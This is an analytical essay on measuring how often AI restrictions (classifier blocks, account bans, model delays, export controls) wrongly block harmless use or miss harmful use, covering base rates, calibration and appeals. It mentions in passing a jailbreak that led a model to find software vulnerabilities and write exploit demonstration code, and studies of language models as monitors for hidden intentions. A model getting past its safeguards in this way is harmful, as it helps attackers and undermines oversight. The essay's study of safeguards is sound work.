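# Estimating how often AI risk restrictions are wrong: false positives and false negatives

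## What it means for a restriction to be wrong

AI companies and governments restrict some uses of AI to prevent harm. A company may refuse a request, close an account or hold back a new model, and a government may order a model offline. A restriction that stops something harmless is a false positive. A false negative, or miss, occurs when a company or government lets through something it should have stopped. Anyone estimating how often these errors happen must first decide what to count and what makes a decision a mistake.

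### The restrictions now in use

Most users will be familiar with blocked or downgraded requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how these work on Claude Fable 5, a general-access model that the company launched in June 2026. Classifiers, which are small automated systems that sort requests and outputs into allowed and restricted, run alongside each conversation. When one flags a cybersecurity request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, in what is called a fallback. The user usually still gets an answer, so a mistaken fallback does less harm than a refusal would, though that may be little help to a professional who needs the stronger model.

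An account ban removes all of a user's access at once. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Not all of those people had done something dangerous. The grounds for a ban in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include breaching the terms of service and opening an account from a country the company does not serve.

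In a vetted-access programme, nobody gets in until the company has checked them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one model under two names. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards designed for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to people in trusted-access programmes. The restriction in such a programme is a refused application, or the wait before the programme opens.

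Companies also delay their own models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

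On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release, and it lifted them on 30 June. Amodei wants a firmer legal basis for such actions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also suggested that the government have authority to block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs and the makers of small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen contrast this with safety advocates' long-standing worry that people can download small models and customize them until few guardrails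 remain. Part of this dispute is about errors. Sacks objects that the rules would burden many models that pose little danger, while the advocates fear that exempting small models would let dangerous ones through.

### Counting the errors

Every decision falls into one of four cells in a table, depending on whether the case warranted restriction and whether the authority restricted it. Suppose a programme screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It blocks 900 of the harmful requests and 9,990 of the harmless ones.

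| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 900 correct blocks (true positives, TP) | 9,990 false positives (FP) | 10,890 |
| Let through | 100 misses (false negatives, FN) | 989,010 correct passes (true negatives, TN) | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- False positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the programme blocks: FP / (FP + TN) = 9,990 / 999,000 = 1%.
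- False negative rate, the share of harmful requests that it lets through: FN / (FN + TP) = 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- Precision, the share of its blocks that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 900 / 10,890 = 8.3%.
- Recall, the share of harmful requests that it blocks: TP / (TP + FN) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%.

The first and third measures count the same 9,990 wrongly blocked people but divide by different totals. These people make up 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests and nearly 92% of the 10,890 blocks. A company defending its programme will be tempted to quote the 1% figure, while its critics will be tempted to quote the 92% figure.

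Whether 8.3% is bad depends on how much harm the errors do. The programme makes 9,990 wrong blocks and 900 right ones, or about 11 wrong blocks for each right one. It does more good than harm on average if stopping one harmful request prevents more harm than 11 wrong blocks cause. That seems true for requests that might help somebody build a weapon, but not for requests that might produce a rude poem.

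Sources define these terms differently. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) uses "false negative rate" for the share of violations among the posts that a platform leaves up. In the invented programme, that would be 100 out of 989,110, or about 0.01%, whereas the definition above gives 10%. Writers on drug regulation often swap false positives and false negatives, because they treat approval as the "positive" decision.

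Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the measure to avoid. The invented programme gets 989,910 of its million decisions right, an accuracy of 99.0%, but a programme that blocked nothing would get 99.9%. Wei and colleagues found the same problem when they ran a crude filter of ten keywords over 1.7 million real comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it does not specify which indicators, so a platform can choose those that make its moderation look good.

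At any given level of classifier quality, lowering one error rate also tends to raise the other. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. A better classifier can lower both error rates at once. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block one way around Fable 5's safeguards. The classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic says it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

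### Three standards for calling a decision wrong

These calculations work only if someone can sort requests into harmful and harmless. The standard for sorting them is called the ground truth, and there are at least three candidates for it.

The simplest standard is the rule as written: a block is wrong if the request does not fall under the rule. Reviewers need only the request and the rule to judge this, and two reviewers with the same rulebook should mostly agree. But someone still has to choose the rulebook. The Digital Services Act covers both content that breaks the law and content that breaks a platform's own terms, and a legal post can still break the terms. Wei and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which of these a reported error rate should refer to.

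Under a second standard, a block is correct only if it prevented harm that would otherwise have occurred. Most people ultimately care about this, but it is a demanding standard. If a would-be attacker can get the same help from another model in five minutes, the block prevented nothing, however nasty the request was.

Under the third standard, the evidence standard, a restriction is wrong if it was unreasonable on the evidence available at the time. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI held back full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex and set up a trusted-access programme for security professionals. Full access would have let developers automate the model at scale. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was acting as a precaution. If the model turns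 out never to have been able to do so, the delay was a mistake by the harm standard. It may still have been right by the evidence standard, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist.

A fair objection to judging a restriction by what the authority knew is that an authority that gathers little evidence can defend almost any precaution as reasonable, and has little incentive to find out more. The objection to the harm standard is that it praises or blames people for luck. Neither objection seems decisive, but they make an error rate hard to interpret unless its author says which standard it uses.

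The export controls of June 2026 show how much judgments can differ depending on the standard used. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon took its concerns to the administration, and Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take down both models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

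The order looks like a false positive by the harm standard. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models on its list. This suggests that an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used other models to get everything the jailbreak offered. The evidence deserves somewhat less weight because Anthropic was the company under restriction and ran the tests itself. The tests also covered only the technique that Amazon reported, and officials may have feared worse ones.

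The order is easier to defend on the evidence officials had on 12 June. The model was three days old, another large company had just got past the model's safeguards, and the comparison with weaker models came later. There was also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic concedes, so governments had no common standard for when to act.

The rule as written is little help in judging the order, because there was hardly a rule. Axios observed that the United States had no clear answer on what evidence should trigger such an intervention, or on how the public would know it was justified. The order did require Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended everybody. For American customers, who fell outside the order, the suspension was wrong by the rule as written, though it is hard to call it unreasonable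 given the time pressure.

### Bad application and bad rules

When a restriction blocks a harmless request, the fault may lie in the rule or in how somebody applied it. Suppose a rule forbids help with writing malicious software, and a classifier blocks a student's question about how antivirus programs work. The classifier misapplied the rule, and better training data or a human reviewer could fix the error. Now suppose a company bans a person who opened an account from an unsupported country and used it for homework. The company applied its rule correctly, so if the ban is a mistake, the mistake is in the rule, or at least in treating that rule as a safety measure. More careful enforcement won't fix it, so the company has to change the rule, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it rewrote the instructions behind Fable 5's biology classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

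When errors are measured against the rule as written, rewriting the rule can lower the error rates without changing what is blocked. If the operator of the invented programme rewrote its rule to cover all 10,890 requests that the programme now blocks, plus the 100 it misses, every decision would stay the same. But precision would rise from 8.3% to 100%, the false positive rate would drop from 1% to zero, and the false negative rate would fall from 10% to under 1%. A broad enough rule makes almost any amount of blocking count as correct. And if a rule leaves out some kind of harm, failing to block that harm never counts as a miss.

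Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely benign, as a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It still counts these intended blocks as false positives, which suggests that it judges them by the likely harm of the request and not by whether the classifier worked as intended.

In the invented programme, the three standards agree about every request, so the true rates (1% and 10%) do not depend on which standard is used. In any real programme, the standards would disagree about some requests.

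### Why the errors stay hidden

The operator of a real programme sees only the table's right-hand column, 10,890 blocks and 989,110 passes, and does not know how either number divides between harmful and harmless.

A blocked request may count as a false positive because it fell outside the rule or because the person would have used the answer harmlessly. A reviewer can check the first by rereading the request, but can't observe the second because the request was blocked. For example, a security engineer and a criminal may ask about the same flaw in the same words. If the model had answered, the engineer would have patched the flaw and the criminal might have exploited it. The block prevents both, and the two log entries are identical. Fallbacks make the effect of a block even harder to judge, because the person did get some kind of answer, which may have been sufficient.

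It is even harder to judge whether delaying a model was wrong. Nobody will learn whether a thief would have stolen the weights of Anthropic's next model had pretraining begun six weeks earlier. A company also delays only a handful of models, which is too few to estimate a rate from.

Misses stay hidden because hardly anyone looks for them. The operator has little reason to review a request that the classifier labelled harmless unless damage comes to light and somebody traces it back. In the invented programme, the 100 misses are among 989,110 passes, about one in 9,900. Wei and colleagues note that in content moderation, estimating precision takes only a random sample of flagged items and people to label them, while estimating recall means searching through everything the system let through. The operator can estimate the number of harmless requests quite well, since nearly all requests are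 harmless. But the number of harmful requests, which is the denominator of both recall and the false negative rate, includes the misses the operator has not found.

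## Why rare harms make error rates hard to read

In the invented programme, only 8.3% of blocks are correct, even though the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks just 1% of harmless ones. Precision is this low because the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful before any screening, is only one in 1,000. Harmless requests are so much more common that the 1% blocked by mistake outnumber the 90% of harmful requests that are caught.

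### Precision depends on the base rate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact relationship. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. The chance that a random request is harmful and the classifier blocks it is b × r. The chance that it is harmless and the classifier blocks it anyway is (1 − b) × f. Dividing the chance of a correct block by the chance of any block gives the precision:

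precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For the invented programme, that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%.

Now suppose the same classifier screens for something much rarer, such as serious attempts to build a biological weapon, and that one request in a million is harmful. Its recall and false positive rate stay the same, but almost every block is wrong. The table shows the results per million requests, with a base rate of 8% for comparison.

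| Base rate | Harmful requests | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80,000 | 72,000 | 9,200 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.009% |

The calculation is easier in odds. Knowing that a request was blocked multiplies the odds that it is harmful by r / f, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 for this classifier. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 11, and odds of 1 to 999,999 become about 1 to 11,100. If one request in a million is harmful, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.00009% for even half of the blocks to be correct.

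Any reported precision therefore depends heavily on the base rate, whether assumed or measured. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, uses 8%, which comes from earlier studies of how many chatbot queries are malicious. Even at that rate, no model had both few enough misses and high enough precision for reliable use. The 8% is a stand-in, since it describes what users ask, while the benchmark concerns how models behave. Requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer than malicious queries in general, so a calculation at 8% would greatly overstate the precision of a classifier that looks for them.

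A classifier's error rates can shift too. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether another model had hidden intentions. When the judges no longer knew which category of intention to look for, Claude Opus 4's false positive rate rose from 15% to 66%. Suppose one case in 1,000 is bad and the judge catches every bad case. At a false positive rate of 15%, about one flag in 150 would be right. At 66%, about one in 660 would be.

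The same arithmetic comes up in debates about scanning private messages for images of child abuse. In heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, the risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer and the political scientist Vera Wilde warn that even an error rate of 0.001% could do devastating damage. At that rate, scanning a billion messages would produce 10,000 false alarms. Wilde adds that mass screening for rare problems also fails when nobody can verify the results, which is often true of blocked requests.

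### What a refusal rate can show

Operators always know one number, the share of all requests that they refuse. This overall refusal rate, R, is the sum of the correct and the wrong blocks:

R = b × r + (1 − b) × f

The false positive rate f can be at most R / (1 − b), because b × r cannot be negative. When harm is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so the false positive rate can be only slightly higher than the refusal rate. The invented programme refuses 1.089% of requests, so its false positive rate can be at most 1.090%. The operator can calculate this limit, which is close to the true rate of 1%, without reviewing any blocked requests.

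However, the refusal rate can't be used to estimate precision or misses. A programme that blocked 10,890 requests at random would have the same refusal rate but catch about 11 harmful requests instead of 900.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. The company has published refusal rates of 0.38% for the 2025 version and 0.05% for the 2026 version, but the two rates measure different things.

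*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared refusals with and without the classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This figure excludes harmless requests that the model would have refused anyway, so it bounds only the false positives that the classifiers add. It is also imprecise, and Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement of the paper that the increase was not statistically significant. If a symmetric margin of error around 0.38 points reaches down to zero, it also reaches up to about 0.76 points.

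The scope of the test also matters. These classifiers looked only for chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues put the false positive rate at about 1.74% of traffic for a similar system whose rulebook also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had tuned an early prototype to put stopping attacks above almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of traffic.

An average over all traffic also hides how much error rates vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam for AI models, the false positive rate was 26%. If chemistry made up 1% of all traffic, blocking 3.4% of it would add only 0.034 percentage points to the overall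 refusal rate, so the average could look excellent even if the classifiers often blocked chemists.

The newer figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used a shadow deployment, running a classifier on live traffic without acting on its results. In the month to 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes every flagged query, harmful or not, but Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and reports an 87% drop from the original system.

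The description is inaccurate, but this matters little because nearly all queries are harmless, so 0.05% is a reasonable upper bound on the false positive rate. The 87% drop is harder to defend because it compares an increase in refusals among conversations in one year with the share of queries flagged in another, for different models. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and ran it on production traffic, it refused only 0.073%. A fall from that figure to 0.05% is a drop of about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers got past them more often.

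None of these figures gives the precision, which is the share of flagged queries that are harmful. The newer system refuses 0.05% of queries, or about 500 in a million. If 100 of the million are harmful and it catches 90 of them, its precision is 18%. If only one is harmful, its precision is at most 0.2%. If 500 are harmful and it flags exactly those, its precision is 100%. The same refusal rate is also consistent with almost any number of missed harmful queries, which Anthropic investigates in other ways, such as paying people to attack the classifiers.

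The newer system lessens the problem of rarity by screening in two stages. A probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. If that 5.5% contained every harmful query, harmful queries would be about 18 times as common there as in all traffic. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them removes errors that either would make alone. But if only one query in a million is harmful, only about 18 in a million of the queries sent to the stronger classifier would be harmful.

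### When no harm has occurred yet

An operator may have no known harms on record. Surgeons face the same situation when a new procedure has not yet injured anybody. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who were claiming zero complications from keyhole surgery that, after n cases without a complication, the risk per case could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

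If each case has the same independent chance p of harm, the chance of n cases in a row without harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p consistent with n harmless cases at the usual 95% confidence level. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the largest p is about 3/n.

If a developer has released five models without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of catastrophe per release is 45%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three works only for more than about 30 cases. Five clean releases therefore can't rule out that nearly half of such releases would end in catastrophe. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but they must base that view on something other than the release record. The formula also assumes that every release carries the same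 risk. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a clean record with weak models may be poor evidence that a stronger one is safe.

If a million requests cause no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 harms in a billion requests. This limit holds only if the requests are independent, and they stop being independent as soon as somebody publishes a jailbreak that thousands of people can use on the same day.

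A bigger problem is that operators count only the harms they hear about. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical evidence, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If only a share d of harms comes to light, the upper limit becomes 3 / (n × d). In the invented programme, 100 harmful requests are among the 989,110 that get through. If each has a 1% chance of coming to light, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the operator hears of none. An operator who then assumed that every miss would be reported would put the upper limit at three misses per million passes, when the true rate is 101 per million. Allowing for the poor detection would raise the limit to about 303 per million, which is above the true rate.

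But an upper limit is a poor estimate of the actual rate. Drug-safety staff use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the results can overstate how common a side effect is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. For example, a developer that treated an upper limit of 45% as the actual chance of catastrophe per release would never release anything.

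A clean record is especially unhelpful when harm is also rare. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test had screened 13,000 babies before her without a single positive. If its false positive rate was zero, Casey certainly had the disorder. If the rate was one in 13,000, the chance that she had it was 4.9%, and at the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000 it was 1.7%. Changing the test's recall mattered much less, since lowering it from 100% to 90% reduced the 4.9% only to 4.5%.

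They started from a prior, an explicit guess made before seeing the data. They assumed a false positive rate of about one in 1,000 and gave this guess the weight of 1,000 earlier tests with one false positive. Adding 13,000 tests with no false positives brought the rate to one in 14,000 and Casey's chance of having the disorder to 5.3%. Other reasonable priors would have put that chance between about 1% and 11%. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy. An operator with a new classifier for a rare harm is in much the same position when it makes its first block, and any precision it quotes will depend heavily on its prior.

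### Holds that guard against a small chance of great harm

Sometimes an authority restricts a model even though it thinks harm is unlikely, because the harm would be enormous. Suppose it holds back 100 models, each because of a 2% risk of catastrophe, and somebody could later find out what each model would have done. If the 2% estimate was right, about 98 of the holds will look needless, and there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that all of them will.

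By the harm standard, this authority's precision is about 2%. Yet it was right about the risk every time. If a catastrophe is bad enough compared with the losses from waiting, all 100 holds were good decisions. Counting needless holds cannot distinguish this authority from one that imposes holds at random.

A fairer test is calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. If an authority is well calibrated, about 2% of the cases it gives a 2% chance of being dangerous should turn out to be dangerous. If 20% do, the authority has been understating the risk, and if none do over hundreds of cases, it has been exaggerating. The test must include the cases the authority allowed as well as those it held back.

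Judging restrictions only by the dramatic cases would distort estimates of how often they are wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that scoring forecasts only when something extreme happens can make even the most skilful forecaster look bad. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after disasters benefit from exaggerating the chance of them, because nobody checks the false alarms. A regulator that gets blamed for catastrophes but never for needless delays has the same incentive to exaggerate risk.

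Calibration takes a long record to establish. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that a good forecaster's "17 per cent" is informative because the forecaster has said it hundreds of times and the predicted events have happened about 17% of the time. A company that delays five models has no such record. If it puts the risk at 2% each time and is correct, there is a 90% chance that none of the five would have caused a catastrophe. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the chance is 99%, so five harmless outcomes are likely either way. Even if the true risk were zero, it would take 149 delays to reject the 2% figure at the 95% level.

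Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the problem is much worse for very small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Using a common scoring rule, they calculate that reliably showing the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts. This number partly reflects their set-up, in which only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%. A record of only small risks would expose exaggeration sooner, but it would still require more model releases than a company is likely to make.

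An obvious objection is that if 98 needless holds out of 100 count as a success, and a handful of holds is too few to judge by, then no outcome could ever prove a restriction wrong. An authority could stop whatever it liked and say afterwards that the risk had been 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it needs a particularly good explanation when a policy has serious downsides, as restrictions on openly released models may. Estimates of the gravest risks also vary so widely that an authority could find an expert to support almost any hold. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 250 times the sceptics' figure.

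The usual reply is that stating a probability makes an authority easier to hold to account. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Stating a probability makes an authority accountable only if the authority records the number before the decision and cannot revise it later. This works best for restrictions imposed thousands of times, such as account bans, because people would soon notice if the authority's probabilities were badly calibrated.

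For rare decisions such as delaying a model, the reasons are easier to test than the probability of harm. A delay usually depends on claims that can be checked within weeks, such as the claim that a model can do something weaker models cannot. Anthropic checked a claim of this kind after the export controls of June 2026 by giving the same tasks to other models. If the claim is false, the delay loses its justification, whatever the stated risk was.

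Lohn proposes that experts give three figures that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. This would make it harder to present a guess as a well-founded estimate. A 2% risk could mean 0.02, 0.98 and 0 from somebody who has studied the danger thoroughly, or 0.001, 0.049 and 0.95 from somebody who knows almost nothing. Both might justify a hold, but an authority that admits to 95% ignorance should use the hold to learn more, and lift it if the danger doesn't appear.

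## Who appeals, and why they are not a fair sample

An operator can't tell from its logs which blocks were mistakes, but the people it blocked often can, so appeals look like an easy source of evidence. An overturn is the cancelling of one restriction because the person affected appealed and won. The overturn share is the number of overturns divided by the number of appeals decided. An operator can safely take an overturn share of 30% to mean that 30% of restrictions are wrong, but only if the people who appeal resemble those who don't and reviewers rarely make mistakes.

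### From a wrong block to an overturn

A wrong restriction is overturned only if the person learns of it, has a right to appeal, thinks an appeal worth the effort, files one, gets a review and wins. The chance of an overturn is the product of the probabilities of these six steps, each calculated among the people who got through the earlier ones. Suppose that 80% of wrongly blocked people notice the block, half of those have a right to appeal, a fifth of those think it worth the effort, and half of those file. Only 4% then appeal, although no single step looks especially severe. If every appeal gets a review and 75% succeed, 3% of wrong blocks are overturned.

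Rightly blocked people go through the same steps with different probabilities. Let w be the share of restrictions that are wrong, a₁ the chance that a wrongly restricted person appeals and gets a review, and v₁ the chance that this person then wins. Let a₂ and v₂ be the same chances for a rightly restricted person. Then:

overturn share = (w × a₁ × v₁ + (1 − w) × a₂ × v₂) / (w × a₁ + (1 − w) × a₂)

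In the invented programme, about 400 of the 9,990 wrongly blocked people appeal and 300 of them win. Of the 900 rightly blocked people, 90 appeal and 9 win. The overturn share is therefore 309 out of 490, or 63%, although 92% of all blocks were wrong.

The gap has two causes. Rightly blocked people appeal more often than wrongly blocked people (10% against 4%), perhaps because a fraudster has more to lose than a student who can reword a question. This lowers the share of wronged people from 92% of everyone blocked to 82% of those who appeal. Reviewers then make mistakes, mostly by rejecting 100 of the 400 justified appeals, so they uphold only 63% of all appeals.

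The overturn share can also be far too high. Suppose a better classifier blocks the same 900 harmful requests but only 100 harmless ones, and people blocked wrongly are much more likely to appeal than the rest.

| | Original classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 9,990 | 100 |
| Appeals against them | 400, of which 300 succeed | 40, of which 30 succeed |
| Right blocks | 900 | 900 |
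| Appeals against them | 90, of which 9 succeed | 9, of which 1 succeeds |
| Overturn share | 309 / 490 = 63% | 31 / 49 = 63% |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 92% | 10% |

An outsider who saw only the overturn share could not tell these two classifiers apart, so it can't be used to estimate the share of restrictions that are wrong. The number of overturns is more useful because it can set a lower bound on the number of mistakes.

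### When the wronged appeal and others don't

The better classifier's appeals roughly fit the predictions of an economic theory of courts. Shavell (1995) argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals let society use what litigants know about mistakes. If it is mostly wronged litigants who appeal, the higher court needs to review only a small set of cases in which errors are common. That may be cheaper than making every trial more accurate.

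In *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (1996), Shavell gives a condition under which only people whose cases the court got wrong will appeal. Let Rc be the average value of an appeal to these people, Rn its average value to people whose cases the court got right, and c the cost of appealing. The condition is Rc > c > Rn. If appeals are so cheap that everyone files, a fee can restore the condition, and if they are so expensive that nobody files, a subsidy can.

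Suppose an account is worth $100 to anyone who loses it, and that wrongly banned people win 75% of appeals and rightly banned people win 10%. An appeal is then worth $75 to the wrongly banned and $10 to the rightly banned, so any total cost between those amounts deters only the rightly banned. If appealing takes $5 worth of time, a $20 fee would do this. But if a rightly banned fraudster's account is worth $1,000, the fraudster's appeal is worth $100, and any fee high enough to deter the fraudster would also deter everyone who was wrongly banned.

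Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process”*, objected that if only the wronged appealed, a rational judge would infer that every appeal was justified and grant it, and then everybody would have a reason to appeal. Shavell answered that procedural rules should require judges to ignore the fact that somebody appealed. Schwartz doubted that rational judges would comply. Shavell replied that a judge who gave the appeal itself as a reason for granting it would look unseemly, and that a higher court might reverse the judgment. An AI company can give its reviewers the same instruction and check their work, so this objection seems manageable.

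Ignorance of the rules is a bigger obstacle, because sorting requires people to have some idea whether they were wronged. Shavell allowed for litigants with imperfect information, but many internet users know less than a litigant with a lawyer. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) built an appeals system for r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with over 29 million members. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 banned users who filled in its form said they did not know why they had been banned, even though the reason was in the ban message. If neither the people who were wronged nor those who weren't can judge their chances, an appeal looks equally attractive to both groups, and no fee or subsidy will separate them.

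This problem may be harder for AI users. A security engineer whose request falls inside the safety margin of Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers has a good complaint if the reviewer judges by harm, but a poor one if the reviewer applies the rule as written. The engineer may not know which standard the reviewer would use.

### Which cases people contest

A second theory predicts that the overturn share says little about the error rate, even when everyone is well informed. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which legal disputes go to trial instead of settling. They placed each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the position of the case with some error. They go to trial only if they disagree enough about the outcome:

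P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and P_d is the defendant's estimate of that same chance. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of a settlement, and J is the amount at stake.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give an example in which the plaintiff's estimate puts the case exactly on the legal standard and the defendant's puts it one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff's chance of winning is then 50% by the plaintiff's estimate and 16% by the defendant's, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower, the chances become 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points. If a trial costs more than a settlement by a fifth of the amount at stake, the first pair would go to court and the second would settle.

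Trials should therefore consist mostly of close cases. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of them, regardless of the law or the share of all claims that had merit, as long as both sides had equal stakes and predicted outcomes accurately. If appeals against AI restrictions worked like this, the share of appealed restrictions overturned would be near 50% whether 5% or 95% of all restrictions were wrong.

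Later research has supported the idea of selection much better than the 50% figure. Nearly all the studies that Klerman and Lee review find a win rate other than 50%, but contested cases do tend to differ from the rest. Studdert and Mello had experts examine medical malpractice files and found that 10% of the claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. Someone who looked only at trials would have underestimated the share of claims that had merit.

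The theory fits AI users badly. They rarely know where a classifier's threshold lies, so they may not contest an obvious mistake, or may appeal a hopeless case. The stakes are also unequal, since a ban may end someone's livelihood while the company loses one customer among millions. And the company doesn't usually bargain over a block, so clear cases aren't settled before review. Newer models of litigation, in which one side has better information, predict that the better-informed side will win more often. In an AI appeal, the company is usually the better-informed side, at least when the dispute is about how the rules apply.

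Klerman and Lee argue that comparing win rates over time or between decision-makers can be informative. They reject Priest and Klein's further claim that we can learn nothing from win rates about the quality of the underlying cases. If an operator's overturn share doubles the week after it installs a new classifier, the classifier probably makes more mistakes, provided the same sorts of people are still appealing.

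### What the European figures show

The largest set of appeals comes from social media. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts, first through the platform. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions this way in two years, and that platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%).

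The 30% is compatible with almost any error rate, although it represents a very large number of corrected decisions. Suppose the platforms' reviewers were as accurate as those in the invented programme, so that 75% of justified appeals and 10% of unjustified ones succeeded. About 31% of appeals would then have been justified. If wronged users were ten times as likely to appeal as others, only about 4% of the decisions that users could have contested would be wrong. If they were a tenth as likely, about 82% would be.

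Users can also take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body. According to the European Commission, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. The higher share may mean that platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions, but it may also mean that people who go to an outside body are more persistent and have better cases.

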